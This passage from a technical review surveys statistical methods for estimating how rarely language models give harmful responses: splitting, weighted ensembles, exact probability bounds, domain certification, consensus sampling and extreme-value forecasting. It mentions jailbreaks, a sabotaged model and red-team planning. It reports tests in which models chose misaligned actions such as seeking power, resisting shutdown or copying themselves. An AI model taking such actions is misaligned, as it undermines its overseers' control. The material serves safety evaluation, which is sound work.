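The prompts are artificial, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial ones for Sonnet. Using a different small model to generate the prompts changed the estimate for Nvidia's Nemotron Nano from 54.5% to 0.93%. The results can be used to compare models on the same prompts, but they don't predict how often users will get very long responses. Tied scores also cause error. If ties let more than a tenth of the samples reach a level, the method still multiplies by 0.1, so the estimate is too low.

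Harmfulness is harder to score than length. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, take their score from the internal activations of Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained to judge safety. The target was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and another model attacked it over 20 turns, rewording its request each time. Because a high score doesn't always mean harm, SCARCE estimates the probability of a high score and converts it:

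Pr(harm) = Pr(high score) × precision / recall.

Precision is the share of high-scoring responses that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful responses that score high. Both come from labelled examples.

The estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average, but the reference rates were uncertain by about 28% either way. The conversion formula reproduces the harm rate of any dataset exactly if precision, recall and the share of high scores all come from that dataset, so close agreement is weak evidence of accuracy if the calibration and reference data overlap. For a second type of attack, the old calibration gave an error of about 42%, and refitting it reduced the error to 2.9%.

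The harm in this test was also rare only by assumption. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, and Wang and colleagues multiplied this rate by an assumed share of attackers among all users. If one user in 1,000 is an attacker, the overall rate is 5 to 25 in 100,000. A tester could measure the attack success rate to within 10% using at most about 2,000 plain samples, then multiply it by the same assumed share. The experiment therefore doesn't show that SCARCE can measure a harm that plain sampling would miss.

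SCARCE has a guarantee that Wang and colleagues call an upper envelope. If the estimate at each level is not too high on average, then with 95% confidence the final estimate is at most 20 times the true probability. Dividing the final estimate by 20 therefore gives a lower bound on the true probability, which could still be much higher than the estimate. By Markov's inequality, any unbiased estimate that can't be negative has the same guarantee, but SCARCE's version also holds if the tester stops early.

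### Splitting partial responses

Language models write one token at a time, so a simpler way to vary copies is to duplicate an unfinished response and let the model continue each copy separately. In October 2026 Liu and colleagues did this with weighted ensemble sampling, a method first developed for simulating proteins. The method starts N responses, each with a weight of 1/N. At regular checkpoints it groups the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to become harmful. It then resamples the responses so that every group has about the same number, and divides each group's total weight equally among its members. The estimated probability of a harmful response is the total weight of the responses that turn out to be harmful.

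Suppose one of eight unfinished responses looks more likely than the others to become harmful. The method makes four copies of it, each with a weight of 1/32, and draws four responses from the other seven, each with a weight of 7/32. If two of the copies become harmful and no other response does, the estimated probability of a harmful output is 2/32, or about 6%.

The estimate is unbiased however the tester forms the groups. In a group with total weight W and n places, a response of weight w fills each place with probability w/W. It therefore gets n × w/W copies on average, each with weight W/n, so the total weight of its copies is w on average. Every token comes from the original model, so the tester doesn't need to build a proposal model or compute probability ratios.

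The grouping does affect precision. A judge's score is not very informative when a response has barely begun, so the best versions first grouped responses by the model's internal activations and later switched to the judge's score. The main test used TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories, with a toxicity classifier as the judge. For one prompt, the probability of a toxic story was about 1.24 in 100,000. The table compares results from 40 runs per method, each with 14,336 responses, to the theoretical results for plain sampling.

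| Method | Standard deviation of one estimate, per 100,000 | Runs with an estimate of zero | Efficiency relative to plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 2.9 | 84% | 1 |
| Weighted ensemble, activations then judge | 2.0 | 3% | 2.2 |
| Weighted ensemble, judge only | 4.8 | 6% | 0.4 |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 7.0 | 91% | 0.2 |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | 3.7 | 11% | 0.6 |

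(Efficiency is the variance of plain sampling divided by the method's variance.)

The best version is only about twice as efficient as plain sampling, far below the 3,000-fold gain in the idealised example. A single run still has a typical error of 160% of the true probability. The true probability is also uncertain, because it is estimated from 13 toxic stories among about a million plain samples.

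A method can find many toxic stories and still estimate their probability badly, because many of the stories can descend from the same few early drafts. Their total weight then depends on the luck of a few draws. Grouping by the judge's score alone produced final responses that were 97% toxic, but its estimates were less precise than those from plain sampling. The reported effective sample size of 751 would imply an error of about 4% if the samples were independent, but the actual error was nearly 400%.

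Liu and colleagues also tested larger models on harmful requests, with 1,024 responses per run. For three requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with risks of 0.25% to 3.8%, weighted ensemble sampling came closer to the reference values than importance sampling. But for the two requests with the highest risks, weighted ensemble sampling had standard errors of 0.52 and 0.76 percentage points, while those of plain sampling would have been 0.50 and 0.60. Weighted ensemble sampling was clearly more precise than plain sampling only for the request with the 0.25% risk, and that result comes from five runs.

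The samples also remain useful if the definition of harm changes. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, importance sampling gave estimates up to 58% too low because its proposal model favored outputs that met the old definition. The weighted ensemble estimates stayed within about 14% of the reference.

### Splitting activations

The method that Parulekar and Liu published in July 2026 estimates, without generating text, how often a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice, as in Wu and Hilton's benchmark. The score is the target token's margin over the most likely alternative, and the event occurs when the margin reaches zero.

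The method records the model's final-layer activations on a sample of inputs and fits a probability distribution to them. It then draws artificial activations from this distribution, discards those with low scores, copies the rest, and moves the copies with a Markov chain. It repeats these steps until the target token has the highest logit, then multiplies the probabilities of the stages. Parulekar and Liu chose a Student-t distribution, which makes extreme values more common than a normal distribution does. In their tuning tests, the normal distribution gave a median loss about five times higher.

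On that benchmark, where probabilities went as low as one in a billion, splitting produced fewer estimates of zero than importance sampling and had less bias than quadratic logit decomposition, the earlier activation-based method. But splitting's errors varied more from token to token.

The main weakness is the fitted distribution. Even a perfect sampler would give the event's probability under that distribution, which can differ from the real one in the extreme region where the event lies. Parulekar and Liu traced some large underestimates to this mismatch, especially for hexadecimal inputs. Some artificial activations may also not correspond to any possible text. Estimates from repeated runs were much closer to one another than to the true probability, so repetition would not reveal the problem.

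### Grading estimates of tiny probabilities

Whether splitting beats the earlier method depends on how the tester measures error. Squared error is misleading because the probabilities are so small. If the true probability is one in a million, an estimate of zero has a smaller squared error than any estimate more than twice the truth. The most common events also dominate the average. A 10% error on an event with a probability of one in 100,000 adds a million times as much to the total as an estimate of zero for a one-in-a-billion event.

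Squaring the error of the logarithm penalizes a tenfold error equally at every scale, but the loss is infinite for an estimate of zero. It also favors the wrong estimate under uncertainty. An analyst who thinks that probabilities of one in 10,000 and one in 100 million are equally likely should report their average, about one in 20,000, but reporting one in a million gives the lowest expected loss. A scoring rule is called proper if reporting the average gives the best expected score.

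Parulekar and Liu propose a proper rule that stays finite at zero. For a true probability q and an estimate p̂, the loss is

q^(α−2) × ∫ (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from q to p̂.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite, and the factor in front makes the loss for a given relative error about the same at every scale. The exponent α sets how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, an overestimate and an underestimate by the same factor get about the same penalty, and above 1.5 the underestimate gets a larger one. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula gives the Itakura-Saito loss, which Wu and Hilton used.

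The table shows the losses when the true probability is one in a million, using the values of ε from Parulekar and Liu's main comparison.

| Loss | Estimate of zero | Ten times too low | Ten times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, in trillionths | 1 | 0.81 | 81 |
| Squared error of the base-10 logarithm | Infinite | 1 | 1 |
| Itakura-Saito | Infinite | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| New rule, α = 1.5 | 1,065 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
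| New rule, α = 2 | 3 million | 6.7 | 1.4 |

With α = 1.5, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. With α = 2, quadratic logit decomposition did best because it tended to overestimate. The new rule lets testers compare methods that return zero without first adjusting their estimates. The penalty for a zero still depends on ε, and testers can only use the rule when they know the true probability. Even the benchmark's probabilities are less reliable at the bottom of its range, because 4.3 billion random inputs produce a one-in-a-billion event only about four times.

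### Sampling whole responses with a Markov chain

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, replace fixed levels with a gradually increasing preference for extreme scores. If P(y) is the model's probability of a response y and φ(y) is its score, they sample from

P_λ(y) = P(y) × e^(λφ(y)) / Z(λ),

where Z(λ) makes the probabilities add up to one. At λ = 0 this is the original model, and a larger λ makes high scores more common. Negative values do the same for low scores.

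The Markov chain cuts the current response at a random point and has the model generate a new ending. For responses of fixed length, it accepts the new version with probability min(1, e^(λ(φ_new − φ_old))). In an example from a talk by Dorman and colleagues, an edit lowers the score from 2.26 to 0.91, and the chain accepts it with probability 87%, which corresponds to λ = 0.1. At λ = 1, the probability would be 26%.

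Dorman and colleagues used ten increasing values of λ in each direction, combined the results with some plain samples, and gave each response the weight

w(y) = 1 / Σ [αₖ × e^(λₖφ(y)) / Z(λₖ)], summed over all values λₖ,

where αₖ is the share of samples drawn at λₖ. This is a form of importance sampling, but P(y) cancels out, so the tester doesn't need the model's token probabilities. The values of Z are unknown, and a method from computational chemistry estimates them all together from the samples. Neighbouring distributions overlap, so the ratios between their Z values link the rare responses to the common ones, much as conditional probabilities do in ordinary splitting.

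The test model was TinyStories-8M, which wrote 100-token continuations of a single prompt. One score was a readability index that estimates the reading age a text requires, and the other was the logarithm of the response's probability. Each method generated about 400 million tokens per score. Plain sampling produced 4.2 million responses and left many of the extreme score ranges empty. According to the lay summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, the new method used 8 million generations to reach responses with an estimated frequency of one in a hundred trillion. The improvement over plain sampling was a factor of 100 million, according to the talk.

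Plain sampling can't confirm an estimate of one in a hundred trillion. When Dorman and colleagues checked their extreme estimates by doubling the length of the chains, some changed by nearly their full value, so the estimates had not converged. The researchers still expect them to have the right order of magnitude.

Dorman and colleagues compute their 96% intervals by resampling whole chains, so the intervals measure how much the chains differ. If every chain is too short, all of them can be wrong in the same direction, and the interval will be too narrow. In places, doubling the chain length changed the estimate by about half the width of the interval. They also discarded samples at any λ where a standard test showed that the chains disagreed, but that test can't detect a kind of response that every chain has missed.

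The extreme responses are useful even without precise probabilities. Many of the least readable texts repeated one syllable dozens of times, and the model assigned some of them a surprisingly high probability. A developer could treat this repetition, which takes little compute to detect, as a warning sign and stop such responses early.

### Unbiased estimates and missed routes

Among these methods, only weighted ensemble sampling is unbiased with a finite number of samples. Subset simulation is slightly biased because it chooses its levels with the same samples it counts, and it has further error if its chains don't explore each level fully. Dorman and colleagues' estimates approach the right answer as the chains get longer. The activation method approaches the right answer only for its fitted distribution, and SCARCE also depends on its calibration.

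As with importance sampling, an unbiased method can still give a misleading answer in most runs. Suppose a harmful event has a probability of one in a million, and 90% of that comes from an unusual type of response that the model starts in one of every 10,000 samples. About 90% of runs with 1,000 starting samples will contain no response of this type. If later copies can't change type, these runs will estimate the risk at about one in ten million, a tenth of the true value. Most of the other runs will give an estimate about nine times too high. Using more starting samples would make the estimate more reliable, which adding levels can't do.

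A poor score causes a similar problem. The score that worked best in SCARCE's language-model tests had an error of 2.6%, compared with 56.6% for one carried over from tests on images of handwritten digits. Some failures may have no useful score. If a model gives a dangerous answer only when the prompt contains an exact password, a nearly correct password produces the same safe answer as any other text. Scoring the answers then gives no intermediate stage to split on, so the tester again has to wait for the password to turn up by chance.

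## Bounds that carry no sampling error

Importance sampling and splitting can both give a badly wrong estimate when the sample misses an important kind of response. A tester who can read the model's token probabilities can avoid this error by adding up the probabilities of particular responses. This gives an exact bound that holds as long as the judge labels those responses correctly.

### The tree of possible responses

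A model's possible responses to a prompt form a tree. The root is the empty response, each branch adds a token, and each path from the root to a tip is a complete response. The probability of a path is the product of its token probabilities, and the query risk is the total probability of the harmful paths. Nobody can add up all these paths, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^225 responses of 50 tokens.

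Adding up the probabilities of only some of the harmful paths gives a lower bound on the total probability of harm, because the missing probabilities can't be negative. Suppose a search finds three harmful paths, each shortened here to three steps.

| Harmful branch | Probabilities of the steps | Probability of the branch |
|---|---|---|
| Answers straight away | 0.002 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.00040 |
| Answers after a disclaimer | 0.03 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.00030 |
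| Apologises, then answers | 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.00009 |

The query risk is at least 0.079%, whatever the rest of the tree contains. The branches must not overlap, because if one were a continuation of another, the sum would count the longer branch's probability twice.

A tester can stop at a branch, instead of following it to complete responses, only if a harmful beginning stays harmful whatever comes next. Nazeri and colleagues build this requirement into their method. A judge that looks for forbidden words meets it because later text can't remove a word. A judge that weighs the whole response may not, since a response could, for example, quote a dangerous claim and then refute it. If the judge doesn't meet the requirement, the tester can count only complete responses.

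### Searching for harmful branches

A poor search makes the lower bound smaller but never false, so the tester can use any shortcut in the search. Nazeri and colleagues start with 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt, and compute the average difference between the target model's internal activations on the two sets. They score each partial response by multiplying its probability by how closely its activations match this difference. The search repeatedly takes the partial response with the highest score, extends it with each of its 10 or 20 most likely next tokens, and has the judge label the results. Harmful branches count towards the bound, and the rest stay available for further search. They use half of the budget for this search and half for extending promising branches with their most likely tokens.

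The seven experiments used Phi-4 and two small Llama models, with six prompts and a budget of 1,000 tokens per run. In the two main experiments, plain sampling found no harmful responses, so its Clopper-Pearson lower bounds were zero. The search gave bounds of up to 3 in 100 trillion for Phi-4 and 6 in 10 million for Llama-3.2-3B. For Phi-4, it found no harmful responses at the lowest temperature and gave a bound of about 10^−34 at the next lowest. The highest bound in any experiment was 1.3 in a million.

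The zeros from plain sampling are unsurprising, because the published upper bounds imply that 1,000 tokens allowed only about 11 to 95 responses per run. The budget also counts one run of the model for each expansion, although scoring the new branches can take another 10 or 20 model runs.

Most of the bounds are too small to matter in practice. If Phi-4's risk were really 3 in 100 trillion, a model answering that one prompt a billion times a day would give a harmful answer about once in 90 years. A bound above zero also proves little by itself. Without truncation, a language model gives every token some probability, so every harmful text has a positive probability. A tester could compute the model's probability of any such text and report it as a positive lower bound without searching.

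The bounds also don't show how much harmful probability the search missed. For a request about hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi, plain sampling from Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 1.0 produced a harmful response 10% of the time, with a 95% interval of 2.7% to 23.5%. The search's lower bound for the same prompt and settings was 5.7 × 10^−16, nearly 50 trillion times smaller than the bottom of that interval. Both results are correct, but a developer who saw only the search's bound could badly underestimate the risk.

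Exact lower bounds are much more informative when a few likely responses carry most of the risk, as when a model repeats memorised training text. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 1 13B a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. Three continuations that exactly or nearly matched the book had probabilities of 14.77%, 14.31% and 6.71%, so the chance of an exact or near-exact copy was at least their sum, 35.79%.

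Beam search looks for such continuations by extending many partial responses in parallel and keeping the most likely ones (here 20) after each token. For another passage, where the risk of copying was about 1%, the lower bound was 89.4% of an estimate from 10,000 samples. The search used about as much compute as drawing 20 samples, which would have had only an 18% chance of containing a copy. Dangerous advice is harder to find this way because it can be worded in a great many ways, each of them very unlikely.

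### What the bound describes

In six of Nazeri and colleagues' seven experiments, the judge labeled a response harmful if it contained a word from a short list. It could therefore flag a refusal that mentioned a listed word, or miss a dangerous answer that avoided the list. False alarms are easy to correct because the search also returns the responses used to compute the bound. People can read them, remove any that are harmless, and add up the probabilities of the rest.

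The search also considered only the 10 or 20 most likely tokens at each step. Top-k sampling uses the same kind of cut-off, giving all other tokens a probability of zero and scaling up the remaining probabilities to add up to one. A bound computed from the scaled probabilities applies to a model run with the same cut-off and temperature, but it can be too high for the full model. If the ten most likely tokens together had a 90% probability at each of 20 steps, scaling would make a 20-token response about eight times as likely. However, the full model can also produce harmful responses that the cut-off rules out.

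Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, avoid the scaling problem by keeping the original probabilities and treating everything they discard as unknown. Following *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025), they keep the most likely tokens until these cover a chosen share of the probability or reach a maximum number. They applied this method to four small open models that refused all 100 harmful requests when always choosing the most likely token. The harmful branches had a total probability of 21.1% for Mistral-7B, 0.4% for two Qwen models and 0.2% for Llama-3.1-8B.

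However, their standard tree kept at most two tokens at each step and stopped after eight tokens. That is seldom enough to give anyone dangerous information, and a response with a harmful opening can still turn into a refusal. The figures are therefore lower bounds on the probability that the judge labels an opening harmful. That probability may be higher than the probability of a harmful answer.

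### Why upper bounds are harder

For an upper bound, the tester has to count every unexplored branch as if it were harmful:

upper bound = 1 − total probability of the responses confirmed harmless.

Suppose the search in the three-branch example has also confirmed harmless responses with a total probability of 70%. The query risk then lies between 0.079% and 30%. A few harmful branches were enough for a useful lower bound, but an upper bound of one in a million on any query's risk would require confirming harmless responses with a total probability of at least 99.9999%.

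*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes both bounds with the program that Chaudhary and colleagues used in their privacy test. The program always explores the most likely unresolved branch next. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order can resolve every branch above a chosen probability in fewer runs of the model. They also count the probability of discarded tokens as possibly harmful, so the upper bound holds for the full model at temperature 1.

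Searching the most likely outputs first can also give better lower bounds than a search aimed at harm. Wadhwa and colleagues compared their program, which searches the most likely outputs first, with their reimplementation of Nazeri and colleagues' harm-directed method on 50 toxicity prompts for Gemma 3 12B. Their program proved a risk above 10% for 47 prompts, and the reimplementation did so for 20.

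The upper bounds were most useful for short answers with few likely alternatives. When the models had to give an email address in at most 16 tokens, the average gap between the bounds was no more than 4.3 percentage points after 15 to 26 runs per prompt. Code was much harder. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on completions of up to 32 tokens.

| Smallest branch probability resolved | Average runs of the model per prompt | Average gap between the bounds |
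|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 219 | 39 percentage points |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,161 | 25 percentage points |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,126 | 15 percentage points |

Twenty-eight times as much computation reduced the gap by only about 60%. If the same pattern continued, reducing it to one in 10,000 would take about 10^15 runs for a single prompt. A 95% confidence bound of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 random responses, none of them harmful, or at most a million runs at this length. Accepting a 5% chance of error therefore reduces the computation needed for the upper bound by a factor of about a billion.

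Even refusals are hard to certify. In another test, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking wrote 301 chains of reasoning that ended in a decision to refuse a request for toxic text. The program could certify only one of these chains as at least 90% likely to lead to a non-toxic answer. A refusal can be worded in many ways, and most were too unlikely for the program to examine.

Each of these bounds applies to a single prompt. Making a claim about an input distribution requires sampling prompts, which reintroduces sampling error. Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 random prompts from their privacy distribution and concluded with 95% confidence that, for each of the five models, at least 42% of the prompts in that distribution had more than a 10% risk of leaking an address.

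### Limiting what a system can release

Instead of analysing a finished model, a developer can build a system whose outputs obey a limit by design. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, do this for systems with a narrow purpose, such as answering medical questions. They pair a capable general model L with a small guide model G, trained only on text from the intended domain. L sees the user's prompt x and writes a response y of N tokens. The guide doesn't see the prompt, and only computes how likely it would be to write y itself. The system releases y if

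L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y),

where the developer chooses k. Otherwise it tries again, up to T attempts in all, and then declines to answer.

In any one attempt, the probability of releasing a given y is either zero, if y fails the test, or L(y|x), which can't exceed the right-hand side. Over T attempts, the probability that the whole system M releases y is therefore

M(y|x) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y), for every prompt x.

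The limit doesn't depend on the prompt, so no jailbreak can raise it. Suppose the guide gives each token of a 20-token off-topic response a probability of 1%, and the developer sets 2^k to 5. With one attempt, the limit is (5 × 0.01)^20, or about 10^−26. If the developer set 2^k to 100 instead, the limit would be 1 and would rule out nothing.

The release rule adapts a method from *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) that compares a model with others trained without access to a given copyrighted work.

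Emde and colleagues tested their system on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions. With k set so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of in-domain responses, the limit was below 10^−10 for 95% of the off-topic test responses. Any particular long text is improbable anyway, so it is better to compare the limit with the general model's probability of giving the same response to an ordinary prompt. For medical questions, the limit was lower by a median of 24 orders of magnitude. A hostile prompt that asks the general model to repeat a text could make that model very likely to produce it, but the limit would still hold.

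Stricter limits cause more false refusals. In the medical test, a limit of 10^−5 on every off-topic test response caused the system to reject 15% of good answers. The score on a medical benchmark, which counted an answer only if the system would also release it, fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. With a limit of 10^−10, the score fell to 47.7%.

### From single outputs to a class of harm

A limit on each output is much weaker than a limit on the chance of any harmful output. If a dangerous answer has 40 places where either of two words would do, it has about a trillion versions. A limit of 10^−10 on each one allows a total of 100, which is no limit at all on a probability. For forbidden responses of N tokens, the formula gives

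chance of any forbidden response ≤ T × 2^(kN) × chance that the guide writes one.

In the 20-token example, the multiplier is 5^20, or about 10^14, so the guide's chance of writing forbidden text would have to be far below one in 100 trillion for the limit to be useful. Emde and colleagues consider the sum over a whole class intractable because the class is too large and too hard to define, so they report the highest limit among a finite set of off-topic examples. An example outside the set could have a higher limit.

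Their example of how to choose a limit doesn't account for this gap. A system that handles ten requests a second receives about 300 million a year, and they suggest a limit of about 10^−9 if the developer can tolerate one off-topic response a year. That limit works for one forbidden text, but a set of 1,000 texts, each at its limit, could produce about 300 such responses a year.

Staying on topic also doesn't make an answer safe. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that their guide may not distinguish between similar sentences with opposite meanings, so a medical system could release dangerous advice. Repeated use weakens the protection further, because an attacker could ask for a forbidden text in pieces. Similarly, according to *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025), the guarantee in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* covers a single prompt but not many.

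Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, do limit a whole class of harm, by combining several models. Their system picks one of the models at random to write a response and computes the response's probability under all of them. If s is the number of models that the developer assumes to be safe, the system releases the response with probability

average of the s lowest probabilities / average of all the probabilities.

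The system declines to answer after R failed attempts. For any set of harmful outputs, however defined, its chance of releasing one is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. Suppose two of three models each have a risk of one in a million and someone has sabotaged the third. With s = 2 and R = 10, the system's risk is at most one in 100,000, even if the developer doesn't know which model was sabotaged.

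The drawback is again that the system may refuse to answer. If the models agree so little that each attempt succeeds only 1% of the time, all ten of ten attempts fail about 90% of the time. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may overlap very little. They also expect less protection against jailbreaks than against sabotage, because some jailbreaks work on many models at once and would raise the risk of even the safest ones. To quantify the system's risk, a developer still needs an upper bound on the risk of the safest models, which for long answers requires sampling.

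## Forecasting the worst queries at deployment scale

Besides a confidence bound on how often harm occurs and an exact bound for a single prompt, a developer may want an estimate of how dangerous the worst prompt will be among far more queries than any test can cover. Jones and colleagues make this estimate with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Engineers use the same theory to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

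The method extrapolates from the highest query risks instead of counting harmful outputs, so it can use even a test in which every response was harmless. Some queries in that test will still have been more likely than others to produce harm.

### Fitting a line to the highest scores

The tester first measures the query risk p of each of m test queries, either by repeated sampling or more cheaply with an unsafe copy of the model. Each risk is then converted to a score,

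ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. A risk of one in a million has a score of −2.63, a risk of 1% has −1.53, and a risk of 50% has 0.37. The two logarithms stretch the range between 0 and 1 over the whole number line, so a line through the scores never predicts a risk above 100%, however far the forecaster extends it.

The quantity to forecast is the 1/n quantile Q(n), the score that one query in n exceeds. Let S(ψ) be the share of all queries with a score above ψ, which statisticians call the survival function. The method assumes that for high scores its logarithm is a straight line,

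log S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative.

By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so −log n = a × Q(n) + b, and therefore

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a.

(Jones and colleagues print log n − b in this formula, which does not follow from the preceding step.) To find a and b, the tester takes the ten highest scores, assigns the i-th highest a survival probability of i/(m + 1), and fits a line by least squares. The forecast risk is then exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

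The case for a straight line comes from a theorem about the maximum of many independent draws. If the distribution of that maximum settles into a stable shape after rescaling, it must belong to one of three families. For one of them, the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the survival function approaches a straight line at high values. Jones and colleagues expect query risks to belong to this family by analogy with language model training, where the logarithm of the error falls steadily as the logarithm of compute grows. The two are similar in that drawing more queries and keeping the worst is also a kind of optimisation.

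The analogy makes a straight line plausible but doesn't prove it. Even if a distribution's maxima converge to a Gumbel distribution, the line may not be straight over the range that matters. The normal distribution meets this condition, but the logarithm of its survival function keeps curving.

### An invented example

Suppose the ten riskiest queries in a test of 1,000 have these probabilities of producing a harmful response: 1%, 0.34%, 0.16%, 0.09%, 0.057%, 0.037%, 0.026%, 0.018%, 0.013% and 0.01%. If the other 990 queries add little risk, an ordinary test with one response to each query would have about a 98% chance of finding no harmful responses.

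The least-squares fit gives a = −3.33 and b = −11.99. For 100,000 queries, log n is 11.51, so the forecast score is −(11.51 − 11.99)/(−3.33), or about −0.14, which corresponds to a risk of 31%.

| Number of queries | Forecast risk of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (highest in the test) | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 31% |
| 1 million | 56% |

In this example, every tenfold increase in queries halves the logarithm of the risk, so the risk rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100, then to one in ten, and then to about one in three. This follows the power law Jones and colleagues report, in which −log p is proportional to n^(1/a).

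These invented scores lie almost exactly on a line. Real scores scatter, and the highest one has a large influence on the fit. If the worst test query had a risk of 5% instead of 1%, and the other nine stayed the same, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 68%. If it had a risk of 0.4%, the forecast would be 21%.

### Three uses of the same line

The table shows forecasts of Q(n), the worst-query risk among n queries. Q(n) is the 1/n quantile, not the expected maximum. At least one of n random queries exceeds this quantile with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 63%, so even a perfect forecast of Q(n) would usually be a little below the risk of the actual worst query.

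Behaviour frequency is the share of queries with a risk above some threshold, such as 50%, so it counts queries that produce harm routinely rather than by bad luck. To forecast it, the tester uses the same line to find the n at which the forecast risk reaches the threshold. In the example, about one query in 550,000 has a forecast risk above 50%.

Jones and colleagues forecast the aggregate risk of at least one harmful output by drawing n random query risks, taking common ones from the test and rare ones from the fitted line, and combining them. For 100,000 queries in the example, the expected number of harmful outputs is about five, and the aggregate risk is over 99%, even though the worst single query has a forecast risk of only 31%.

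### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trained only to be helpful, write 100,000 queries for each of 19 requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models (the versions before safety training). They used results from 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

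The forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For comparison, the researchers fitted a normal curve to all the scores, which amounts to assuming that −log p is log-normally distributed. That method underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the straight line. The normal curve did worse because its shape is determined by ordinary queries, which are a poor guide to the extreme ones.

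| Quantity forecast | Average error of the straight line | Average error of the log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choices | 1.0 | 4.1 |

(Errors are in orders of magnitude, so 1 means a factor of ten. The first three rows concern dangerous substances.)

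An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average, assuming both figures cover the same forecasts. Many of the true values were also tiny, some below one in 10^30, where even a huge relative error has no practical effect. With tests of 1,000 queries instead of 100, the average error fell from 2.0 to 1.3 orders of magnitude.

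The behaviour-frequency results are more encouraging because they cover cases where a developer most needs a forecast. Jones and colleagues made these forecasts only when queries above the threshold were too rare to expect even one in the test. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of about six, compared with several thousand for the log-normal fit. Averaging the forecasts from many random test sets reduced the error to a factor of 2.4, although a tester with that many sets could pool them into one larger test.

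The last two rows of the table come from a different kind of experiment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company uses to adapt a model to a job such as sales or medical advice. The same model then answered 107 multiple-choice questions under these prompts. Each question offered one acceptable action and one misaligned action, such as seeking power, resisting being shut down or copying itself elsewhere. The query risk was the probability that the model chose the misaligned action.

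The worst-case forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. Many of the forecasts were easy, because some prompt in the test had already made the misaligned answer more likely than the alternative. Where no prompt had, the advantage was much smaller, with average errors of 14 points for the forecasts and 18 for the log-normal fit. When the researchers combined groups of ten questions into a single measure, the log-normal fit had a slightly smaller average error in percentage points. A model's choice between two printed options may also differ from what it does when it can act freely.

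Jones and colleagues also tried using the forecasts to plan red-teaming. With a fixed budget, a tester can generate many attacks with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. A tester who followed the forecasts would have chosen the option that found the more dangerous query 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often overall. When the risks uncovered by the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

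### What stood in for harm

In most of the tests on dangerous substances, the researchers computed quantities directly from the model's token probabilities instead of measuring the probability of a harmful answer. Sampling enough responses to 100,000 queries per substance would have been very expensive. For worst-query and aggregate risk, they wrote one harmful sentence per substance and computed the probability of that exact sentence. The resulting values are very small and understate the real risk, because the model could give the same information in many other words.

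For behaviour frequency, they used the probability of one revealing keyword, given that the model had already written the beginning of the sentence. This probability is much larger, but it applies only to an attacker who can write the beginning of the model's response. Angell and colleagues criticise this reliance on manually written sentences.

In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues came closer to measuring real harm. They sampled 100 to 500 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained the keyword anywhere. Their forecasts of the worst-query risk were off by a factor of 1.5 (0.17 orders of magnitude), compared with a factor of three when they assumed that the worst future query would be no worse than the worst test query. When the highest risk was below 50% in the test but above 50% in the larger sample, the forecasts predicted the crossing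 75% of the time.

This is the best evidence that the method works on realistic outputs, but it covers easier forecasts, for at most 10,000 queries. Sampling 500 responses per query was also too few to distinguish a risk of one in 10,000 from zero. A response that contains the keyword is not always useful to an attacker.

All of the experiments have two further limits. The forecasts come without uncertainty estimates, so a developer can't tell a solid forecast from one that depends on a single odd query. They also assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, although attackers adapt and ordinary use changes.

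### Where the errors come from

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses why the straight-line forecast is wrong even when the test and future queries share a distribution, and divides the error into three main parts.

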